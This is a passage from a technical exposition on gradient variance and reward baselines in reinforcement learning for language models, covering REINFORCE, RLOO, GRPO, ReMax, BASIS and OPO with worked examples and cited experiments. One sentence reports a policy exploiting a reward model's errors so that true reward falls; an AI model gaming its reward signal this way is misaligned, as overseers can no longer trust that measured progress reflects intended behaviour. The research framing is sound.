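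We can extend the running example from two tokens to $T$. Each token is A or B with probability 1/2 and has its own logit, and the reward is still 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise. Without a baseline, the estimate for the first logit is 1/2 after an A and 0 after a B. Its mean is 1/4 and its mean square is 1/8, so its variance is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. For any other logit, the estimate is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability when the first token is A, and 0 otherwise. This estimate has mean 0 and variance 1/8, twice the variance for the first logit, even though these other logits don't affect the reward.

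| | First logit | Each other logit | All $T$ logits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1/4 | 0 | length 1/4 |
| Variance with rewards 0 and 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 | $T/8 - 1/16$ |
| Variance with rewards 10 and 11 | 27.56 | 27.63 | $27.63\,T - 1/16$ |

The last row adds 10 to every reward, which doesn't change the task. The first logit's estimate becomes 5.5 after an A and −5 after a B. The average is still 1/4, but the variance is 441 times as large, so reducing the standard error for that logit to the size of the gradient now takes 441 samples instead of one. A reward model learned from comparisons can easily produce an offset like this, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. A suitable baseline removes the offset.

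A policy can't learn if all its completions earn the same reward, so some spread in rewards is necessary. Doubling the reward gap between good and bad completions doubles both the gradient and the noise that the gap causes, and halving the learning rate undoes both increases.

### Noise grows with length

The score of a completion is the sum of its token scores, $S = \sum_t s_t$ with $s_t = \nabla_\theta \log p_t$. For any fixed prefix, $s_t$ averages to zero. Take an earlier token $k < t$. The prefix before $t$ already determines $s_k$, so

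$$\mathbb{E}[s_k \cdot s_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_k \cdot \mathbb{E}[s_t \mid x, y_{<t}]\big] = 0$$

Token scores are uncorrelated, however strongly the tokens themselves depend on one another. When one squares the sum, the cross terms average to zero and only the squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\|s_t\|^2$$

The same formula covers completions of varying length if the score counts as zero after the end-of-sequence token. If tokens contribute similar amounts on average, the expected squared norm is proportional to length. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sum to a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the example, the true gradient has length 1/4 for any $T$, but the standard deviation of the whole estimate is about 5 at 200 tokens.

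This argument covers only the scores, and the cross terms can come back once the reward multiplies them. *COPC* (2026) gives the exact variance for a completion as the sum of the tokens' own variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Suppose two tokens share a single logit, as tokens in a real model share parameters, and only AA earns a reward of 1. Each token's contribution has variance 3/64, which adds up to 3/32, but the variance of the whole estimate is twice that, 3/16, because the reward makes both contributions nonzero at the same time.

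He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, ignore these covariances and predict that variance is proportional to completion length. They checked the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B by sampling 128 completions for one randomly chosen mathematics question, computing the gradient from each, and measuring its squared distance from the mean of all 128. In the last layer's attention projections, that distance grew in proportion to length.

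Length is a less reliable guide to the squared score norm of a single completion. Li and colleagues estimated these norms from token probabilities and found that they varied widely among completions of the same length. Some longer completions had smaller norms than shorter ones for the same prompt, because a long stretch of predictable text can contribute less to the norm than a few uncertain words.

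### Confident tokens and rare tokens

The reason lies in the output layer. A language model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If the model samples a token of probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability is $1 - p$ for its own logit and minus the other token's probability for each of the rest. The squared norm of this vector is

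$$1 - 2p + \sum_v \pi_v^2$$

where $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. *DEEPO* (2026) derives the average over the token that the model samples, which is $1 - \sum_v \pi_v^2$. That is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would differ.

| Next-token distribution | Likelier token drawn | Rarer token drawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
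| Two tokens at 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| Uniform over 32,000 tokens | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

(The running example has 1/4 for an even choice because it uses one logit per position, where a softmax over two tokens has two.)

When the model draws a token with 99% probability, that token contributes almost nothing. The average contribution at that position is a hundred times larger, about 0.02, because the 1% of draws that pick the other token contribute 1.96 each. Confidence still reduces the noise considerably, since the average for an even choice is 0.5, which is 25 times larger. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) relates this average to entropy and finds values near 1 for a spread-out distribution and near 0 for a confident one. A randomly initialised model has noisy values near 1 at every position, while a pretrained model has them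 only where the text could plausibly continue in many ways.

These gradients are with respect to the logits, but training updates the parameters. Li and colleagues show that the gradient norm for the last weight matrix is proportional to the logit gradient norm, because modern models normalise the vector that enters this matrix to a nearly constant length. Extending this to the other layers requires assuming that they pass gradients back evenly in all directions. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on logic puzzles with GRPO, where the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - p$.

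As a result, low-probability tokens dominate the update. When Yang and colleagues updated the model on only the tokens with probability below 0.25, the probabilities of all tokens changed in nearly the same pattern as under the full update. Tokens with probability above 0.75 often moved in the wrong direction. Those with a positive advantage should have become more probable, but slightly fewer than half did.

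For one token, the squared norm of the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logits never exceeds 2, so a long completion needs many surprising tokens to have a very large score. Jiang and colleagues warn that rare choices can produce gradients of unbounded size because the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, which is true of the gradient with respect to the probability itself.

### Does a strong starting point solve the problem?

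Ahmadian and colleagues make the best-known argument that this noise hardly matters. Many earlier papers, including Ranzato's, had found REINFORCE too noisy for the enormous action spaces of text generation. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those experiments started from random or weak models, whereas preference tuning starts from a model that has gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and the prompt narrows its choices further. They argue that large, erratic updates are then much less likely, so reducing variance isn't worth biasing the gradient. They support this with an ablation of PPO's bias–variance setting, which a later section covers.

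They also found that most of the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. In their fine-tuned Llama model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 together had over 90%.

If the top token's probability averages 60%, the sum of squared probabilities averages at least 0.36. By the formula above, the squared logit-gradient norm then averages at most 0.64, compared with almost 1 for a random model. The true figure may be well below 0.64, since an average of 60% probably mixes near-certain tokens with open choices, but the measurement alone establishes only a modest reduction in noise. A good starting point probably helps at least as much by strengthening the signal. Ranzato's random policy rarely sampled anything worth reinforcing, and the same algorithm worked after supervised training,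 which is consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation.

Their experiments did not test long completions. On the dialogue dataset, the Llama models trained with reinforcement learning averaged between 16 and 61 tokens per answer, and the one trained using REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline averaged 47. The experiments also averaged over large batches, with 2,048 completions per batch for Llama. In the running example without a baseline, a batch of that size gives a standard deviation of 0.05 at 47 tokens, well below the gradient's length of 0.25. At 8,192 tokens, the same batch size gives a standard deviation of 0.71.

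### Collapse on long outputs

Li and colleagues trained at that length in 2026. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model without preference tuning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The policy generated 16 completions for each problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. They used each batch for a single update, as in plain REINFORCE. They compared methods including GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline), so these runs already had baselines computed from other completions of the same problem.

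The models typically improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient norm surged and test accuracy collapsed with it. Training was even more fragile when Qwen2.5-7B wrote and ran Python code over up to five turns. In that setting, the competing methods failed within about 100 steps, except for one that filters out invalid attempts, which collapsed later.

The strongest evidence that variance caused the instability is that changing only the baseline kept training stable, even with 16,384-token completions or ten turns of tool use. A baseline barely affects the average gradient, so its benefit must come mainly from reducing noise. The surge in variance is weaker evidence because the variance estimate in these experiments comes from token probabilities. It rises automatically when a policy becomes less confident, so a policy that was already falling apart for another reason would show the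 same spike.

The failures may also have come from a mismatch between the software that generated the completions and the software that trained the model. The two computed slightly different probabilities, and the gap widened in the runs that failed. Correcting for it with importance ratios made the single-turn runs more stable but did not stop the runs with tools from failing. Noise and mismatch probably both contributed, and each can make the other worse.

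Jiang and colleagues report a similar pattern for agents that act over several turns. GRPO was stable in short interactions but prone to sudden collapse in long ones, whereas PPO remained stable but learned more slowly. They point out that a successful or failed search can drastically change the chance of a correct final answer, and a baseline fixed at the prompt does not adjust for that change. They also attribute the instability partly to rare tokens, which the model produces more often when tool outputs put it in unfamiliar contexts.

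Training with long outputs can avoid collapse. *JustRL* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained for 4,000 steps with a simple recipe. Its completions averaged about 8,000 tokens at first and later settled between 4,000 and 5,000, and its entropy showed no lasting drift. The recipe clipped its updates, so this was not a test of unmodified REINFORCE.

The argument from strong initialisation holds in the setting where Ahmadian and colleagues tested it, with short answers, a fine-tuned starting model and a KL penalty. It can't safely be extended to answers a hundred times as long. The 2026 runs also started from strong pretrained models, and a group baseline was not enough to protect them. But those runs had no KL penalty and no learned reward model, so we can't tell from them what length alone would do to preference tuning.

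### When the rewards barely differ

Low variance is no guarantee of progress, because the gradient itself can disappear. Subtracting the mean reward $\mathbb{E}[r]$ leaves the gradient unchanged, so it equals the average of $(r - \mathbb{E}[r])\,S$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its length:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2}$$

The gradient for a prompt is close to zero when nearly all of the probability is on completions with the same reward, whether that reward is high or low. In the running example, suppose the policy produces an A first only once in a thousand completions. The gradient for the first logit falls from 0.25 to 0.001, even though the policy earns almost none of the possible reward. The variance for that logit also falls, from 0.0625 to 0.001, but the standard deviation is now 32 times the gradient, whereas before the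 two were equal.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind in which the reward's standard deviation is raised to the power 2/3. (For rewards between −1 and 1, combining the inequality above with the sum over tokens gives a somewhat tighter bound.) They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 and T5-base on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts for which the pretrained model's completions earned nearly the same low reward. In one of these datasets, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead. PPO, the algorithm used in these experiments, raised the reward much less on prompts with low, nearly constant rewards than on other prompts.

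Poor exploration could explain that result, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. To test this, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks where they could compute the exact gradient from the reward of every label. Even without sampling noise, training still stalled on the inputs with little reward spread, while supervised training fit them quickly.

On NarrativeQA, PPO with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.10, and the usual adjustments (higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus) all did worse. A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's contribution, so the prompts with vanishing gradients remain negligible compared with the rest. The Adam optimiser has the same limitation because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. Supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. A reduced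 version, with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples, led to 96% of the reward that full fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning therefore also serves to make the policy produce some completions that are better than others.

The gradient also depends on the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks completions, whereas the gradient depends on how far apart it scores them. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives all completions nearly equal rewards therefore produces almost no gradient.

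Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO against several reward functions, all normalised to a common scale. They used a separate high-quality reward model in place of true human preferences. Five of the reward functions were ordinary trained models, which ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own completion pairs correctly and had reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63. Another ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, because they had made it by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with this perfect ranker than with less accurate models. Across all the reward functions, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own completions. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed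 model, and they do not claim that accuracy is harmful in general.

For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell, as the policy exploited their errors. A larger spread in rewards makes the policy learn faster whatever the reward model favours. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the largest spread produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

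## Choosing the baseline that is subtracted from the reward

Adding 10 to every reward in the running example made the estimate for the first logit 441 times as noisy, and subtracting 10 again would remove the added noise. In a real task, nobody knows in advance what to subtract. Most common baselines are estimates of how well the policy does on a given prompt, and they differ in how much computation they need and on which prompts they are inaccurate.

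### What a baseline may depend on

Let $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the completion's score, and let $b$ be independent of $y$ once the prompt is fixed. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\,b\,S \mid x\,] &= \mathbb{E}[\,b \mid x\,]\;\mathbb{E}[\,S \mid x\,] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[\,b \mid x\,] \cdot 0 = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line uses independence, and the second uses the zero mean of the score. So the mean of $(r - b)\,S$ equals the mean of $r\,S$, which is the gradient. The proof doesn't require $b$ to be constant or well chosen. The baseline can come from past batches, other completions or a second model, but not from the completion whose reward it is subtracted from. If $b$ were that completion's own reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

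A baseline that satisfies this condition can still be noisy or wrong. Write $V(x)$ for the policy's average reward on prompt $x$. Since $r$ and $b$ are independent given the prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathbb{E}\big[(b - V(x))^2\big]$$

The first term is the spread from the previous section, which no baseline can reduce. The second is the offset, which is now the baseline's mean squared error as an estimate of $V(x)$. If the size of the score is unrelated to the reward, choosing a baseline means estimating $V(x)$ with little compute.

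In the running example, $V = 1/2$. With that baseline, a completion that starts with A gives the first logit a gradient of $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$, and one that starts with B gives $(-1/2) \times (-1/2) = 1/4$. Every sample now equals the true gradient for that logit. Each of the other logits receives $+1/4$ or $-1/4$ at random, and the variance of its gradient estimate falls from 1/8 to 1/16.

### One number for all prompts

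The cheapest baseline is an average of past rewards. Williams used an exponential version,

$$b_t = \gamma\, r_{t-1} + (1 - \gamma)\, b_{t-1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

in which $\gamma$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Ahmadian and colleagues use the plain average of all rewards since training began. Either one means storing a single number. The plain average lags behind an improving policy: if the average reward has climbed steadily from 0 to 4, the baseline is still at 2.

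REINFORCE++ avoids the lag by averaging rewards over the current batch. Hu (2024) presented it as REINFORCE with several techniques from PPO and no value network. Its baseline is $b = \frac{1}{B}\sum_j r_j$ for a batch of $B$ completions, usually one per prompt. This average includes the completion's own reward, but the effect is negligible in a batch of several hundred.

Both averages ignore the prompt, and rewards differ a lot between prompts. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with their ReMax algorithm, rewards within one small batch ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. After a full pass through the data, they still ranged from about −8 to 7.5. Suppose half the prompts have an average reward of 5 and the other half −5, and rewards for completions of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. With a baseline of 0, the mean squared difference between reward and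 baseline is 26, of which 25 comes from differences between prompts. In each batch, almost every completion of a high-reward prompt becomes more probable, including poor answers to that prompt. These errors cancel over many batches because the gradient estimate is unbiased, but its variance is about 26 times what it would be if the baseline were each prompt's own average reward.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *BASIS*. Using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model partway through training on mathematics, they estimated each problem's true average reward from 256 completions and compared several baselines with it. The batch mean did worst on very easy and very hard problems, because it pulled the estimates for both towards the middle. When the standard deviation of the true averages within a batch rose from 0.21 to 0.31, the batch mean's mean squared error nearly doubled, roughly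 in line with the variance, which rose from 0.04 to 0.10.

### The reward of the greedy completion

ReMax gives each prompt its own baseline by generating a second completion, in which the policy always picks its most probable token:

$$b(x) = r(x, y^{\text{greedy}}), \qquad y^{\text{greedy}}_t = \arg\max_v\, \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y^{\text{greedy}}_{<t})$$

The baseline can be the reward of the greedy completion. Greedy decoding involves no sampling, so this baseline is independent of the sampled completion $y$ and the gradient stays unbiased. The baseline also adjusts as the policy changes during training. However, it requires a second generation and a second call to the reward model for every prompt, and the algorithm doesn't train on the extra text.

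Li and colleagues compared ReMax with plain REINFORCE on a dialogue dataset, using a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model for both. Plain REINFORCE had much larger gradient norms and ended with lower rewards. This is good evidence for using a prompt-specific baseline, but it doesn't show that ReMax's greedy baseline is better than other prompt-specific ones.

The weakness of this baseline is that the greedy answer's reward may be far from the average reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the baseline can only be 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is right, correct samples have an advantage of 0 and wrong ones −1. If it is wrong, correct samples have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones 0. The policy therefore learns only from samples whose reward differs from the greedy answer's. In the running example, the variances stay at 1/16 and 1/8, the same as with no baseline, although the baseline would remove an offset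 of 10 added to every reward.

### Other completions of the same prompt

If the policy generates $k$ completions for a prompt, each can be compared with the mean reward of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

This is the leave-one-out baseline, and REINFORCE with it is called RLOO. Completion $i$ isn't used to compute its own baseline, so the proof above applies. Kool, van Hoof and Welling used this baseline in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019) to train a model that plans short tours through 20 points. They found that taking several samples per problem reduced the data needed to reach the same performance. Their 2020 paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*, credits the formula to earlier work by Mnih and Rezende (2016).

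Every completion sampled in RLOO contributes to the gradient as well as to the baseline, whereas ReMax uses its greedy completion only for the baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring RLOO. Sampling several completions per prompt either takes more generation time or reduces the number of prompts covered. For example, 512 completions cover 512 prompts with one completion each, but only 64 with eight each.

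With $k$ completions, the baseline is a random estimate of the expected reward, with a mean squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(k-1)$. Adding this to the variance of the reward gives $\mathrm{Var}(r) \times k/(k-1)$. With two completions, this total is about double the variance that a perfect baseline would leave, and with eight it is about 14% higher.

In the running example, the variance of the whole $k$-sample estimate is exactly $1/(8k(k-1))$ for the first logit and $1/(16(k-1))$ for each of the others. Averaging $k$ samples with no baseline gives variances of $1/(16k)$ and $1/(8k)$, respectively.

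| Completions | Baseline | First logit | Each other logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| 2 | Leave-one-out | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 2 | Exactly 1/2 | 0 | 1/32 |
| 4 | None | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| 4 | Leave-one-out | 1/96 | 1/48 |
| 4 | Exactly 1/2 | 0 | 1/64 |

With two completions, leave-one-out doesn't reduce the variance for any logit, and it increases the variance for the first. Half the time both completions earn the same reward, so both advantages are zero and the pair contributes nothing to the gradient. With four completions, leave-one-out reduces every variance by a third. If the rewards are 10 and 11 instead, averaging two samples without a baseline gives a variance of about 13.8 for every logit. The leave-one-out variances stay at 1/16, because a constant added to all the rewards cancels in the subtraction. Even $k = 2$ can therefore be a large improvement for a learned reward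 model, whose overall reward level is arbitrary.

Many programs subtract the mean of the whole group, $\bar r$, instead. This breaks the independence condition, since $\bar r$ contains $r_i$, but the damage is easy to calculate. The group mean is $\frac{1}{k} r_i + \frac{k-1}{k} b_i$, so

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{k-1}{k}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the direction of the update does not change. Han and Hu conclude that the two baselines are equivalent in practice, because adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the factor. The exception is a loss with a term that doesn't shrink along with the advantages, such as a separate KL penalty. With two completions per group, the reward's gradient is then halved relative to the penalty's.

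### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is not part of the baseline, and the unbiasedness proof doesn't cover it. The division multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it changes how much the prompt counts but not which completions the update favours. If four of eight completions are correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33 and the advantages roughly triple. At a success rate of 1% in a large group, the factor is about 10.

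For large groups and 0/1 rewards there is a neat way to write what GRPO then maximises. Let $p(x)$ be the success rate on a prompt. Dividing its gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

so the objective is the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, in place of the average success rate. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% on one problem is worth about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another. So is raising it from 98% to 99%.

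The usual objection to dividing by the group's standard deviation is that it overweights prompts the policy almost always or almost never solves. Some people might want the extra weight on prompts it almost never solves, since this gives rare successes on hard problems more influence. The extra weight on prompts it almost always solves is harder to defend. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, drops the division and subtracts only the group mean. The update then follows the gradient of the average reward again, and Han and Hu regard the result as practically the same algorithm as RLOO.

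Preference tuning raises a further problem, because a learned reward model rarely gives two completions exactly the same reward. Rewards of 2.00 and 2.01 become advantages of −1 and +1 in a group of two, and so do rewards of 0 and 4. If the difference between 2.00 and 2.01 is only reward model error, dividing by the standard deviation turns that error into a full-sized update. The division does counteract the vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues described, in which prompts with nearly equal rewards contribute almost nothing, but it amplifies small errors as much as small real differences.

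### Borrowing information from other prompts

Gong and colleagues wanted the accuracy of a group baseline with only one completion per prompt. Their method, BASIS, starts from a guess $v_i$ for each prompt's average reward and corrects all the guesses using the rewards in the current batch. The baseline is a weighted average of the rewards on the other prompts, with weights chosen to minimise the squared error while keeping the estimate unbiased. For rewards of 0 and 1 the formula simplifies to

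$$b_i = v_i \times \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} r_j / (1 - v_j)}{\sum_{j \ne i} v_j / (1 - v_j)}$$

The fraction compares the batch's rewards with the guesses, giving the most weight to easy prompts. If the rewards are 10% higher than predicted, a guess of 0.30 becomes a baseline of 0.33.

The guesses come from completions of every prompt that the starting model generates before training. If it solved a problem with frequency $p$, BASIS assumes that training has since raised this to

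$$v = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

which is the success rate of the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. A very large $\beta$ leaves $p$ where it was, and $\beta = 1$ turns 0.20 into 0.40. At each step BASIS picks the single $\beta$ for which the baselines best fit the batch's rewards.

In the accuracy test described above, its mean squared error was 69% lower than the batch mean's, and also lower than that of the group mean or the leave-one-out mean with eight completions. Leave-one-out with eight completions is already within 14% of the noise that a perfect baseline would leave, so improving on it gains little per completion. A single-completion method can also fit eight times as many prompts into a batch.

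Gong and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with 512 completions per step. They combined each baseline with three update rules: GRPO, GPG (which has no importance ratios and so is closest to plain REINFORCE) and GSPO (which uses one importance ratio per completion). The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Update rule | Eight per prompt, group baseline | One per prompt, no baseline | One per prompt, batch mean | One per prompt, BASIS |
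|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

BASIS took about half the time because it ran for 150 steps and the others ran for 300; its steps were no faster. The reported time covers only the online phase and excludes generating the completions beforehand. With GSPO, the plain batch mean outperformed BASIS, though after twice as many steps. The largest difference in the table is between no baseline and any baseline, and even that nearly disappears with GSPO.

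BASIS applies one correction to the whole batch, so it can't adjust separately for algebra and geometry when the policy has improved at only one of them. When a guess is very close to 0 or 1, the weights become unstable and the method falls back on a baseline of zero, which is reasonable for a problem the policy never solves but a poor choice for one it always solves. Fitting $\beta$ to the same batch also slightly breaks the independence condition, and Gong and colleagues suggest fitting it to the previous batch instead. Most of their tests used checkable answers. In one preference-tuning run on a dialogue dataset, BASIS reached higher training rewards in the later stages than using no baseline or the batch mean.

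### The baseline with the least variance

So far the target has been the average reward. That is the right target only if the size of the score is unrelated to the reward. In general the part of the variance that depends on $b$ is $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2\,\|S\|^2]$. Setting its derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\,\|S\|^2\big] = 0 \qquad \Longrightarrow \qquad b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\, r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}$$

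The best constant is an average of rewards in which each completion counts in proportion to its squared score norm. Its distance from the ordinary mean is

$$b^* - \mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\|S\|^2,\, r)}{\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2}$$

so the two agree when reward and squared norm are uncorrelated, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes. There are other settings in which the mean is optimal. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find that the best constant baseline equals the long-term average reward in the low-bias limit of a method that discounts future rewards.

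For language models, the mean reward and the best baseline $b^*$ can differ because correct and wrong answers differ in length. Suppose correct answers have 100 tokens and wrong ones 300, both kinds are equally common, and the squared norm is proportional to length. The mean reward is 1/2, but $b^*$ is $100/400 = 1/4$. The long wrong answers cause most of the noise, so the best baseline is closer to their reward of 0. Using $b^*$ instead of the mean reward lowers $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2\,\|S\|^2]$ by a quarter.

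A confident policy is another reason. Suppose training has raised the probability that the first token is A to 0.9 in the running example, while each of the other tokens is still equally likely to be A or B. The score for the first logit is now 0.1 after an A and −0.9 after a B.

| Baseline | Variance, first logit | Variance, each other logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.225 |
| Mean reward, 0.9 | 0.0576 | 0.0225 |
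| Greedy reward, 1 | 0.0729 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1825 |

For the first logit alone, the best baseline is 0.1, and using the mean reward is much worse than using no baseline. This is because the rare B has by far the larger score, so the baseline must be close to B's reward. For the other logits, the mean is best. With 200 tokens, the other logits dominate the sum, and the best single baseline for the whole completion is 0.899, almost exactly the mean. Williams's original rule allowed a separate baseline for each weight, which would suit both kinds of logit but is impractical with billions of parameters.

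The first column is an instance of a result that Li and colleagues proved for ReMax in the case of two possible answers with positive rewards. The greedy baseline reduces variance as long as the better answer isn't already too probable, and can increase it afterwards. Working through the two-answer case gives the threshold

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{r_{\text{worse}}}{r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}}$$

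for the probability of the better answer. The published statement has $r_{\text{better}}$ in the last numerator. This must be a misprint, because the threshold would then never be below 1 and the variance could never increase. Li and colleagues also note that the mean-reward baseline has the same drawback. They don't mind it, since slower learning near the end may protect against over-optimising the reward model. The table suggests a further reason not to worry: in a long completion, the tokens that decide the reward contribute only a small part of the noise.

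Computing $b^*$ exactly would require a separate gradient for every completion. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, replace the squared norm with the completion's length $l_i$:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i l_i\, r_i}{\sum_i l_i}$$

The resulting algorithm, OPO, assumes that token gradients are roughly orthogonal and that their norms all follow the same distribution. Its baseline needs no extra computation, but it includes the completion's own reward. This multiplies the advantage of completion $i$ by $1 - l_i / \sum_j l_j$, so longer completions lose more of their advantage. If one completion in a group of eight has 8,000 tokens and the rest have 1,000 each, the long one keeps 47% of its advantage and the others keep 93%. Leaving each completion out of its own average would fix this.

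Hao and colleagues compared OPO with GRPO on mathematics, using each batch once and sampling eight completions of up to 24,000 tokens per problem. With a single attempt per problem, OPO scored 68.5% on the AIME 2024 competition and GRPO 68.0%; on AIME 2025, OPO scored 50.0% and GRPO 50.2%. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, OPO scored 84.0% to GRPO's 83.3% on the 2024 problems, and 85.3% to 81.3% on the 2025 problems. These differences are small, since each contest has only 30 problems. They also can't be attributed to OPO's weighting by length, because OPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation as well.

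In their 2026 work on long outputs, Li and colleagues argue that length is a poor substitute for the norm, because longer completions in a group often had smaller norms. Their estimate instead sums the squared logit-gradient norms from the previous section over a completion's tokens.

They also let the baseline change from token to token. At position $t$ their Optimal Token Baseline is

$$b_t = \frac{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}\, r_i}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}$$

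where $W_t^{(i)}$ is the sum of those squared norms over the first $t$ tokens of completion $i$. A completion that has been full of uncertain choices up to that point pulls the baseline towards its own reward. The formula minimises a tractable substitute for the variance and not the variance itself, whose exact minimum would involve interactions between all the positions.

The table shows the average of each method's highest scores on four mathematics benchmarks during training. The first results are for Qwen3-8B-Base writing each answer in one go, and the second are for Qwen2.5-7B using Python as a tool.

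| Baseline | One go | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 57.0 | 45.6 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| Weighted by length (OPO) | 60.1 | 48.1 |
| Weighted by estimated squared norm | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 61.5 | 58.4 |

Weighting helps, but weighting by the norm does no better here than weighting by length, although the norm is the better-founded choice. The argument for the norm rests more on stability, which peak scores don't measure. When Li and colleagues replaced the norm with length in their two baselines, both runs collapsed early. The large gain with Python comes from varying the baseline along the completion.

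With the Optimal Token Baseline, groups of four completions performed about as well as groups of 32, and used 66% fewer tokens in single-turn training and 68% fewer in training with Python. Both group sizes used this baseline, so the result doesn't show that four completions with it match 32 with an ordinary group mean. It does imply that most of the benefit of a large group was noise reduction, which a better baseline can partly provide.

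All these formulas assume that the completions come from the current policy. For completions from an earlier policy, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives an optimal baseline whose weights depend on the importance ratios as well as the norms.

### Baselines and where training ends up

Williams thought a baseline did more than reduce noise, which is the only role the theory so far gives it. In his single-unit example from the first section, with rewards of 3 and 2 and no baseline, most updates lowered the probability of the better output. With a baseline of 2.5, every update raises that probability, by $0.375\rho$ when the unit samples the better output and by $0.125\rho$ when it samples the worse one. The average change is still $0.19\rho$. Without the baseline, the unit takes a random walk that drifts towards the better output but can still get stuck at the worse one. Any baseline between the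 two rewards prevents the unit from getting stuck there.

He reported something similar for units that draw a number from a normal distribution and learn both its mean and its standard deviation. If rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the standard deviation could shrink to zero before the mean reached a local maximum of the reward. The unit stopped exploring because whatever output it happened to try was reinforced. From these and other simulations, he concluded that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning and sometimes changes its outcome. Learning seemed only slightly faster with the variance-minimising baseline than with the mean reward as the baseline.

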